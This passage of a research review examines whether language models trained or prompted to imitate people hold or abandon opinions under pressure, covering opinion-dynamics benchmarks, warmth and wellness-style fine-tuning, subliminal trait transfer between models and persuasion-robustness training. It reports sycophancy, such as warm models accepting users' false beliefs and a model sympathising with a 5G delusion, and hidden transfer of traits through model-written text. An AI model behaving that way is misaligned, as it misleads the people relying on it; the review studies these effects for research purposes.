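| Public, convergence | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Halving the private update error is a large improvement, and with new people every reduction in the table was statistically significant. But an error of 0.90 is still large on a scale with only five steps between its ends. For comparison, the researchers added random noise to people's real ratings. Noise with a standard deviation of one point shifts a rating by about three quarters of a point on average, after rounding to the nearest step. The fine-tuned twins' final private ratings were off by 0.98, so they were less accurate than real ratings with that much noise added.

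The convergence error deserves more attention than the average change in spread, because the average can be accurate even when predictions for individual groups are poor. With new people, the fine-tuned twins' average change in private spread was within 0.04 of the human average, but they missed each group's real change by 0.56 on average.

### Who moved, and towards whom

Chuang and colleagues also counted how many people went from each opening stance to each final stance, which gives a table with six rows and six columns. They made the same table for the twins and measured the distance between the two:

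distance = ‖twins' table − people's table‖ / ‖people's table‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so identical tables have a distance of 0. With new people, fine-tuning reduced the distance by 0.44 for public opinions (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56) and by 0.69 for private ones (0.46 to 0.80). The untuned twins had moved from both ends of the scale to the middle too often. After fine-tuning, more of them stayed at the ends, as people do.

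This is good evidence that the fine-tuned twins, as a population, change their opinions more like real people do when challenged. The table doesn't match each twin to its own person, so it can't show whether the twins that changed their opinions are the ones whose people did too.

The researchers also tested whether participants moved towards their first partner's stance. They correlated the initial gap between the two stances with the later change in the participant's stance. The models that over-converged most also followed their first partners most strongly, and more strongly than people did. Part of any such correlation is automatic, since a participant who starts at 1 can only have partners at or above 1 and can only move up. But that applies to both people and twins, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

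In one discussion about whether news organisations report well on government leaders, a participant started with a rating of 1 and complained that billionaires owned the big outlets. The participant spoke to three partners, one of whom suggested that the participant was "blind or a moron", and still finished at 1. The untuned twin started from the same rating and post, but was soon exchanging long messages with its partners about fact-checking partnerships and watchdog bodies, and finished at 6. The fine-tuned twin finished at 1.

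However, the fine-tuned twin faced less pressure than the person did. The person's last partner thought that news organisations mostly did a good job, while the twin's last partner held a view close to the twin's own, preferring local newspapers because they seemed less biased. In the twin's second conversation, it and its partner had also got stuck repeating nearly the same sentence to each other. So even if a twin ends with the same opinion as its person, it may not have resisted the same pressure.

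### Average stubbornness or the person's own

All of the fine-tuning in DEBATE used pooled messages from more than 500 groups, and the model then simulated people who were not in those groups. Its only information about each person therefore came from the prompt.

So the benchmark can't show that training on one person's words passes on that person's firmness, and there is a simpler explanation for its results. Most people in these discussions more or less kept their opinions. The untuned model was too accommodating, and training on thousands of human messages made it less so. In the line "twin's drift = *a* + *b* × person's drift", this would lower the constant *a* for every twin without raising the slope *b*. We would also expect improvement on new people and new topics, because a general reluctance to change one's mind isn't specific to a person or subject.

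The model may have learned slightly more than a single average. It could have learned that people who certainly disagree move less than people who only lean that way, which would explain why more of its twins stayed at the ends of the scale. This is a real difference between individuals, but a model that relied on it alone would give the same firmness to everyone with the same opening rating, so a stubborn person who started at 3 would get a pliable twin.

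In the full simulation, every fine-tuned twin talks to other fine-tuned twins, which may argue less persuasively than untuned ones, and this could also account for some of the change. Fine-tuning reduced the private update error by 0.88 in the full simulation and by 0.57 in next-message prediction, where the partners' words are fixed. Less persuasive partners are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though in next-message prediction the twins could also read the real replies of the people they imitate.

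It would be useful to compare the fine-tuned models with a baseline that predicts no change for anyone. This baseline has no information about individual firmness, and its update error is the average size of people's own changes. If more than half of the participants ended with the opinion they started with, "no change" would also be the best single prediction for the whole group, because the median minimises average absolute error. If a fine-tuned model did no better than this baseline, there would be no evidence that it had learned which people change their opinions.

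The benchmark's published baselines don't include this one. The data are public, so it would be easy to add. The nearest published baseline is a model of opinion change named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round, it replaces a person's private opinion with a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.924 × old opinion + 0.076 × first partner's public stance

Chuang and colleagues fitted the weight of 0.924 to the training groups in the full simulation. If somebody starts at 6 and their first partner stays at 1, the formula moves them to 5.62, then 5.27, then 4.94, a drop of about one point after three rounds of total disagreement. The formula uses the same weight for everybody, so all people are equally stubborn in it and differ only in their own and their partners' starting opinions.

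According to Chuang and colleagues, simple baselines of this kind can be competitive with language models at predicting how stances develop, though they can't write messages. If a baseline with one shared number for stubbornness does about as well as the fine-tuned model, the model's scores are little evidence that it captures how stubborn each person is.

The prompts further complicate the comparison because each one states the person's opening position, which the twin can use when it responds. When the researchers removed the opening rating and first post from the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model they had not fine-tuned for this test, convergence roughly doubled. The change in spread went from −0.28 to −0.57 for public opinions and from −0.32 to −0.59 for private ones.

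The untuned twins may have held their positions only because the prompt kept repeating them. But removing the reminder also removes the position itself, and four copies of the same model with no stated opinions will tend to fall back on that model's own view. They would then agree with one another without having given in to pressure. Either way, the result should worry anyone who expects an author model to stand firm without a reminder, because its views have to come from its weights. DEBATE does not test whether fine-tuned twins would hold their positions without the reminder.

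### Matching each change to its own person's

A slope or correlation between people's changes and their twins' changes would address the problem more directly than an average error. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that this correlation was weak for prompted twins of 341 people.

The people came from an earlier experiment on political beliefs. In each of three rounds, they rated a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw how several other participants had rated it and why, and could revise their own rating. The researchers gave each twin the person's demographic details and scores on five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, then showed it the same statements and peer responses. Three rounds per person gave 1,023 comparisons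 for each of 12 open models.

The twins changed their ratings more than the people did on average. They also conformed more, according to a measure that Proma and colleagues call social influence:

influence = correlation between (peers' average − own first rating) and (own second rating − own first rating)

The people scored about 0.32 on this measure. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, eight of them significantly, with the highest at 0.55. Qwen3 4B scored −0.02, so its revisions had almost no relation to what the peers thought, which is also unlike people. Bigger models weren't reliably closer to the human figure. Gemma 3's larger version was closer than its smaller one (0.34 versus 0.49), but Qwen3 32B conformed more than Qwen3 8B.

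The social influence measure can overstate conformity because the first rating appears on both sides of the correlation. If someone's first rating is partly random and happens to be unusually low, the peers' average will be above it, and the second rating probably will be too, even if the person ignores the peers. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.2 to make their answers more varied. This may have made the first ratings noisier and added to the apparent conformity, although the prompt included each twin's first answer.

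The prompt's wording may also have encouraged the twin to change its opinion. It asked for a short rationale "explaining your update", which implies that there will be one. DEBATE told its twins that they could keep their beliefs, but its untuned twins still yielded too much, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the general tendency to yield.

These twins also didn't start from the same ratings as their people, which matters more for judging individual firmness. They had to guess the first rating from demographics and personality, and the best model's guesses had a correlation of only 0.31 with the real ratings. If a person starts at 4, sees peers averaging 1, and moves to 3, a twin that starts at 1 has no reason to move. The two changes don't match, but we can't tell from this whether the twin would have been as firm as the person from the same starting point.

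The weak correlation therefore combines two failures, at predicting what people believe and at predicting how they revise those beliefs. DEBATE largely avoids the first by giving each twin its person's opening stance, but it summarises how well twins predict revisions with average errors. Giving twins those opening stances and then calculating the correlation used by Proma and colleagues would separate the two failures. Their result does show that a sketch of someone's background and personality isn't enough to make a twin's opinion change when that person's does.

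A search found no other study that compares a twin's change of mind with that of the person it models. The closest result was *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), which studied 301 young adult smokers who had each rated ten messages meant to help them quit. Each twin received its person's background and seven of those ratings, then predicted the other three.

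The best twins gave exactly the right rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on whether the question was about a message's content, its help with cravings or its help with quitting. Models without the person's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time. This suggests that a few examples of how somebody responded to persuasive messages can be more useful than a description of the person. Someone building a twin might do better with a few records of the person being challenged than with a long biography.

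But people can rate a message as helpful without being moved by it, and these smokers already wanted to quit, so the messages weren't opposing them. The gain may also come from rating habits. Some people rate almost everything as very good, and seven earlier ratings reveal that habit. The conventional statistical models in the comparison couldn't detect it because they used only the smokers' characteristics.

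### Which arguments change a mind

Two people can be equally firm overall but yield to different arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests whether models yield to the same arguments as people. It uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly mark the replies that change their view.

The researchers formed 3,016 pairs of replies to 2,262 posts. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models then judged each reply separately. In the main condition, the researchers prompted the model to answer as the poster, with the post's title and text as its own position, and to state whether the reply had changed its view. The prompt included nothing else about the poster, so this was a prompted twin built from a single piece of the person's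 writing.

Agreement with the real outcomes was slight. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since half of the replies had succeeded, chance agreement is 50% no matter how many of a model's answers are yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with a kappa of 0.178, meaning it was right about 59% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did worst, with a kappa of 0.079, or about 54%. The models' answers matched one another considerably more than any model's answers matched the posters'.

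Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. A reply counted as unsuccessful if the poster didn't mark it, even if the poster changed their mind later in the exchange, and a small concession counted the same as a complete reversal. People who post on this forum have also asked to be challenged, so they may be unusually open to persuasion.

Even so, the models and the posters differed systematically. Replies that brought in words the post hadn't used, which the researchers treat as a sign of new content, were more likely to change posters' views but less likely to change models'. Confident language made replies more successful with posters but had no clear effect on models. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with 42% of posters but only 24% of the time with models, though there were only about 60 such replies. A model could therefore change its view as often as the person does overall and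 still resist the arguments that would have persuaded that person.

The overall rate depended heavily on how the researchers framed the task. In a second condition, they asked the models to judge as outside observers whether the reply would change the poster's view, and all eight became more resistant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. When it played the poster, it wrongly rejected successful replies in 8.0% of all its judgements and wrongly accepted unsuccessful ones in 37.6%. When it judged as an observer, the shares were 38.2% and 8.6%.

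These figures imply that Gemini accepted about 80% of the replies when playing the poster and about 20% when observing. Its total error rate hardly changed, from 45.6% to 46.8%, so the new framing made the model accept far fewer replies without making it better at identifying which arguments had really worked.

Chen and colleagues suggest that playing the poster brings out sycophancy, because the model then receives the argument as a message from a user. People usually show the opposite bias, expecting persuasive messages to affect others more than themselves. The DEBATE twins also spoke in the first person, as an author model normally does when a user argues with it. Some of the twins' over-convergence may therefore come from speaking as a participant in a conversation, regardless of whom they are imitating.

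## Experiments on what else changes when a model is trained on a style

When Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on real discussions, its twins yielded less. But those discussions contained human style, opinions and reactions to disagreement, so any of these could have made the difference. Other experiments control the training text more closely. Several change the tone of a text while keeping its content the same, though none copies a private individual.

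Changing a model's tone may also change how firm it is under pressure if the persona account is right, but it should not if the surface account is right.

### Teaching a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the best-controlled test of this kind in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while preserving each reply's exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten replies. After two passes through the data, the models sounded clearly warmer, according to both human raters and an automatic measure.

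The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers, covering trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. In half of the conditions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Some messages included a remark about the user's mood, their relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer.

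| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an increase of 7 points is large.

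The first row has little to do with firmness, because the user hasn't suggested any answer. The 11 points in the fourth row overstate how much more the warm models gave in, because they would have made about 7 points of those extra errors anyway. The remaining 4 points or so come from a greater tendency to follow the user's belief and are the best estimate of the change in firmness.

The user stated a belief in the same message as the question, so the models never had to abandon an answer they had already given. But each model answered every question both with and without the belief, which approximates a comparison of answers before and after pressure. The effect might be larger in a longer conversation, since Yao and colleagues found that assistants lose much of their resistance when the user makes the claim in a second message.

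Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in their error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0.

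Asking for warmth in the prompt instead of fine-tuning for it had a weaker and less consistent effect. Accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama when users stated wrong beliefs.

These results favour the persona account over the strictest surface account, because training that targeted tone also changed how readily the models went along with a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns to produce warmth may lose some honesty. On the persona account, warm phrasing is evidence that the writer dislikes contradicting people.

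A simpler possibility is that the models learned to concede from examples, without inferring a character. The warm style included "validating language", and it's hard to validate somebody without conceding a little. Opening a reply with "It makes total sense that you see it that way" makes it warmer, but also brings it closer to agreement. GPT-4o could have added many such phrases without changing any facts. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, but a check that the facts had survived wouldn't necessarily catch these small concessions.

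The experiment shows that training on tone can change firmness, which is evidence against assuming that an author model's manner and its resistance to pressure are separate. It doesn't show that the change would make the model more like the author, because the model may only have learned how accommodating warm people tend to be. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists, but they haven't tested whether this works.

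### True answers in a credulous voice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used a narrower set of texts with less in them to agree with. They prepared scientifically accurate answers to 100 questions about food safety, then a second version that kept the content but used the voice of a polished wellness magazine and described food as pure or compromised. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version.

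The wellness-style model pushed back less than the original GPT-4.1 when users described dangerous delusions, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the claim. The wellness-style model's reply was sympathetic and called the user's wish to take decisive action "completely understandable". A third model, trained on answers that were pseudoscientific in content as well as tone, scored 0.10.

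This also favours the persona account. Questions about storing and cooking food give a model few chances to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, and the answers were accurate. The wellness-style model also became more credulous about alternative medicine, religion and even the weather, while the model trained on plainly scientific answers did not. GPT-4.1 seems to have associated the magazine's voice with a certain kind of person and adopted some of that person's views.

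But the model may have pushed back less because its views changed, not because it became less firm. A model already inclined to say that 5G is dangerous has less to dispute when a user says so. Measuring how much the model's views had shifted would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Graham and colleagues' other datasets make it more plausible that the model infers a character. They trained GPT-4.1 on a classical music snob's answers about music, and the model then gave right-wing answers on some subjects and left-wing answers on others, including the environment. This mixture would be surprising if training had simply pushed the model's politics in one direction, but it is easy to imagine a professor with such views.

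They also compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing five of the same training examples. On the training topic, the prompt produced most of the change that fine-tuning did. On other topics, it usually shifted answers in the same direction, but much less. If the same is true of firmness, a prompted twin could match an author model on the subjects the author wrote about but differ from it on others.

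When Graham and colleagues rewrote their political training answers in an assistant's usual tone, keeping the content, the shifts on other topics became weaker. Converting a philosopher's essays into tidy questions and answers before training a model on them may therefore remove part of what the essays convey about the philosopher's character.

### An essay on evolution in the style of Donald Trump

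The warm and wellness styles belong to types of people. *Subliminal Learning*, a page of posts on the forum LessWrong about hidden transfer of traits between models, lists a January 2026 experiment that used one particular person's style.

Anders Cairns Woodruff took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini rated almost all of the rewrites politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. Woodruff then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rewrites and gave the resulting model the political compass test ten times. The test asks how far one agrees with a series of political statements.

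The fine-tuned model's answers were significantly more authoritarian than those of the original GPT-4.1. A model trained on equal parts rewritten and original excerpts also gave more authoritarian answers, but the shift was smaller.

If the style caused the shift, this is good evidence for the persona account. An essay on natural selection contains almost nothing about how much authority a government should have, so the model must have shifted its politics because it associates them with the style. But Trump is one of the easiest authors to recognise, so the result may not extend to unknown writers.

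However, the political compass test measures positions, and nobody disputed the model's answers, so the experiment didn't directly test the model's firmness. Trump has a reputation for rarely backing down, so a model that had taken on his character should have become more resistant to pressure as well as more authoritarian. Woodruff could have tested this by objecting to each answer without giving a reason and then asking the question again.

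### Whether the rewriting model passed on the trait

A commenter on the experiment asked how it differed from subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard demonstration. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and the student sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

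Something similar could have happened here. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training text while imitating Trump, and its word choices may have carried traces of an authoritarian character that no human reader would notice. If so, GPT-4.1 would have picked up the politics from those traces, and the visible style may have played no part.

The objection is serious because the two models are closely related. In the original experiments, subliminal learning appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that it worked only when teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike. Subliminal learning doesn't require lists of numbers, either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a teacher's preferences could pass to a student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, which is close to what Woodruff's rewriting involved.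 The effect was strong for only two of the five preferences tested, though, and all of them were about animals.

The commenter asked whether Woodruff had repeated the experiment with models that don't show subliminal learning with each other, such as a GPT model and a Qwen model, but nobody in the thread replied. Repeating it that way would help but might not rule out subliminal learning, because *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (draganover, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) reports that normal-looking text transferred positive feelings about Ronald Reagan, Stalin and New York City between different model families.

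It would be better to use text that people wrote themselves, such as Trump's own posts about golf, than text rewritten by a model. Author models are also normally trained on the author's own words. If GPT-4o-mini's hidden traces caused the whole shift, we would learn almost nothing from the experiment about what a model picks up from an author's real prose.

This objection applies less to the warmth study. GPT-4o rewrote its training text too, but the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models also became less accurate, and they aren't closely related to GPT-4o. Graham and colleagues repeated their economics experiment on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. As with GPT-4.1, conservative answers about economics moved it to the right on other subjects and progressive answers moved it to the left, but the rightward shift was only about a fifth as large and the leftward shift about half as large.

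Fine-tuning can also change a model's politics for reasons unrelated to the character in the text. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal version to become more liberal and the Southern version more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other. If Terry had trained only the Southern version and it had happened to become more conservative, the result would have seemed to confirm the persona account.

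Woodruff's experiment would therefore be more convincing with a second set of excerpts in the style of a politician with opposite views. Graham and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and their opposing datasets mostly moved GPT-4.1 in opposite directions.

Training data might make a model less firm even if the text contains no visible concessions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a teacher model's habit of agreeing with users can pass to a student through neutral data. That training method teaches a model to favour one answer over another, unlike fine-tuning on an author's prose. Still, people who build author models often use an assistant to clean up, shorten or expand the author's text. If the habit can also pass through ordinary fine-tuning, using the assistant might make the author model more agreeable.

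### Writing like one model and claiming to be another

A different set of experiments in 2026 separated the style of a text from its real source. Researchers already knew that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 answers from another model may start claiming to be that model. The new experiments tested what happens when the model writing the answers imitates a third model. For example, Gemini would answer users' requests in the style of Claude, and a student model would train on the answers.

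The teachers were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each imitated the other two, sometimes from a prompt that named the model to imitate and sometimes from three unlabelled examples of its answers. The researchers removed explicit references to identity and fine-tuned three students, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, for a total of 36 fine-tunes.

They measured style with a classifier trained to tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart, which identified the right teacher 82% of the time. They measured claimed identity by asking each student 22 questions about what it was or who had made it, eight times each. They compared each student with one trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers to see how far it had moved towards the imitated model.

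On average, the students' writing moved 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated model. They claimed to be that model 0.3 points more often, a change the researchers could not distinguish from zero. More successful imitation did not make these claims more common. In the strongest case, Gemini imitating GPT, the researchers trained each student three times with different random seeds. The students' writing moved about 30 points towards GPT, but they claimed to be GPT slightly less often.

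At first, this result appears to clearly support the surface account. The students learned to write like the imitated model but did not acquire another of its properties, which shows at least that a style can transfer without everything that usually goes with it.

The students' claims about which model family they belong to complicate this reading, because they tended to match the model that had really written the text. Students claimed to belong to that model's family 17.7 points more often than they did after training on answers written by people. Some clue to the real author apparently remained, even though the text no longer mentioned anyone's identity and its style was partly disguised. The researchers suggest that the clue is a subtle fingerprint that imitation doesn't remove, but they haven't identified it. The disguise was also far from complete, since the classifier still attributed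 the largest share of the students' writing to the real author in 35 of the 36 cases.

DeepSeek behaved differently from the other students. After it trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude, its claims about its identity shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28 points when Gemini's prompt had named Claude, and by 16 points when Gemini had worked from examples. Whether training on a style also changes the identity a model claims may therefore depend on which models are involved.

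A claimed identity is only the name or company that a model gives when asked. It doesn't measure how the model represents itself internally or how it behaves. Claiming to be Claude is more like stating a position than holding it firmly, and the researchers didn't test whether students that claimed to be Claude responded to disagreement as Claude would. An author model could introduce itself as Daniel Dennett and then abandon his views at the first objection, or insist that it was an AI program and defend those views for an hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about firmness, though it is good evidence that one trait can change without another.

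It does give builders a reason to be careful with AI-generated training text. If a philosopher has written too little to train on, a builder might have an assistant write several thousand more paragraphs in the philosopher's voice. A model trained on those paragraphs could learn the philosopher's style along with some of the assistant's other traits, possibly including its agreeableness.

### Agreeable characters and agreeable answers

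The persona account assumes that models associate kinds of people with ways of responding to others. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested one such association in 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first filled in a 40-item questionnaire about how trusting, cooperative and sympathetic each character was. It then played the character and answered 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement.

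In nine of the 13 models, the characters that a model rated as more agreeable also agreed with users more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the other four models, one agreed with everything regardless of character, and in GPT-OSS 20B the more agreeable characters agreed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.48).

So most of these models associate a pleasant character with going along with people, as the persona account requires. But Shah and colleagues used only prompts, which stated the characters' personalities outright, so a model could follow them like any other instruction. An author model has to learn its author's personality from prose about other things and store it in its weights. The models had also taken no position on the opinions they were asked to agree with, so the test measured willingness to agree more than willingness to give in.

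Assigning a model any character often changed how much it agreed by more than switching between characters did. In the same nine models, the characters agreed less on average than the model with no character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 means agreeing every time. This resembles the case where twins track the differences between their people but are all off by the same amount. A researcher who saw only that a twin yielded less than the plain assistant might attribute this to the person being imitated, even though almost any character would have had the same effect.

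*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) instead changed the model's weights through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Each scoring guide rewarded or discouraged one of 20 randomly chosen values, such as self-expression or clinical precision. Models rewarded for self-expression inappropriately agreed with users more often than models discouraged from it, and the effect was reversed for clinical precision.

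The paper's preferred explanation is that training on a value changes sycophancy when the scoring guide for that value happens to reward or penalise agreement. This is closer to the surface account, because the model learns a habit from what the training rewards and need not infer anything about a person. The result could also support the persona account, since a clinician seems likely to be firmer than a free spirit, but the paper's explanation is simpler. It is also the simpler explanation of the warmth results, if the warm replies contained small concessions.

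### Training resistance directly

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) deliberately showed a model how to hold its ground, which none of the experiments above did. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether posts were hateful. They then argued for the wrong answer over four turns, using repetition, apparent logic, emotion or claims of expertise. GPT-4o wrote the arguments and was allowed to make up facts.

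After each turn, the researchers asked the original question separately and checked which answer the model now gave a higher probability. This kept them from mistaking a firm tone for a firm position. A model's robustness was 100 minus the percentage of questions on which it started with the right answer but lost it by the fourth turn.

For each model, Huang and colleagues collected 500 cases in which it had abandoned a correct answer under persuasion. They fine-tuned it on 400 of them, with replies that identified the persuasive tactic and kept the correct answer, and tested it on the other 100. They also tried instructing the original model to maintain correct answers under persuasion.

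| Model | Robustness before (%) | With the instruction (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning on 400 examples made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to mislead and more than doubled Mistral's robustness. It barely helped the two Llama models, which had trained on their own failures. The fine-tuned models' initial accuracy was still between 92% and 99%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures.

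It's hard to tell why the models differed so much. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the open models by training a small number of added weights, so the difference in method may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's lead. It can't explain the gap between Mistral and Llama, which were trained the same way. For an author model, these differences mean that the same quarrels could teach one starting model a great deal and another almost nothing.

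Firmness can therefore be trained, at least in some models, when the examples show it. This is consistent with both accounts, since a model could either copy the demonstrated replies or infer a firm character from them. The results by subject fit copying a little better, because a model that had taken on a generally firm character should have improved more evenly. In tests without additional persuasive tactics, Mistral's robustness rose from 54.5% to 99.2% on hateful posts and from 33.6% to 79.0% on medical questions, but only from 58.6% to 61.8% on general facts. Qwen 2.5 72B also improved greatly on the first two subjects, but fell from 71.5% to 58.3% on general facts.

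The instruction alone produced most of GPT-4o-mini's improvement, and it worked better than fine-tuning for both Llamas. Someone who only wants a stubborn model may not need any examples. Matching a particular person's stubbornness is harder, because few people could write an instruction that accurately describes when they give in.

Asking a model to state its confidence can also make it less firm. In a second version of the test, the models had to state their confidence with each answer. This lowered the robustness of GPT-4o-mini from 60.1% to 46.0% without fine-tuning, but didn't affect the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned Mistral's robustness fell from 79.3% to 51.2%, which removed most of its gain from training. Researchers who ask an author model to rate its certainty after every objection may therefore make it look less firm than it would be in an ordinary argument.

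Every argument in the test supported a false answer, so the right response was always to hold firm. A model that ignored all arguments would score 100%, so GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% doesn't show whether it would still accept a good one. The training examples had the same limitation, because none showed a model changing its mind for a sound reason. Examples for an author model would have to include enough objections that the author accepted, and enough that the author resisted, for the model to learn the difference.
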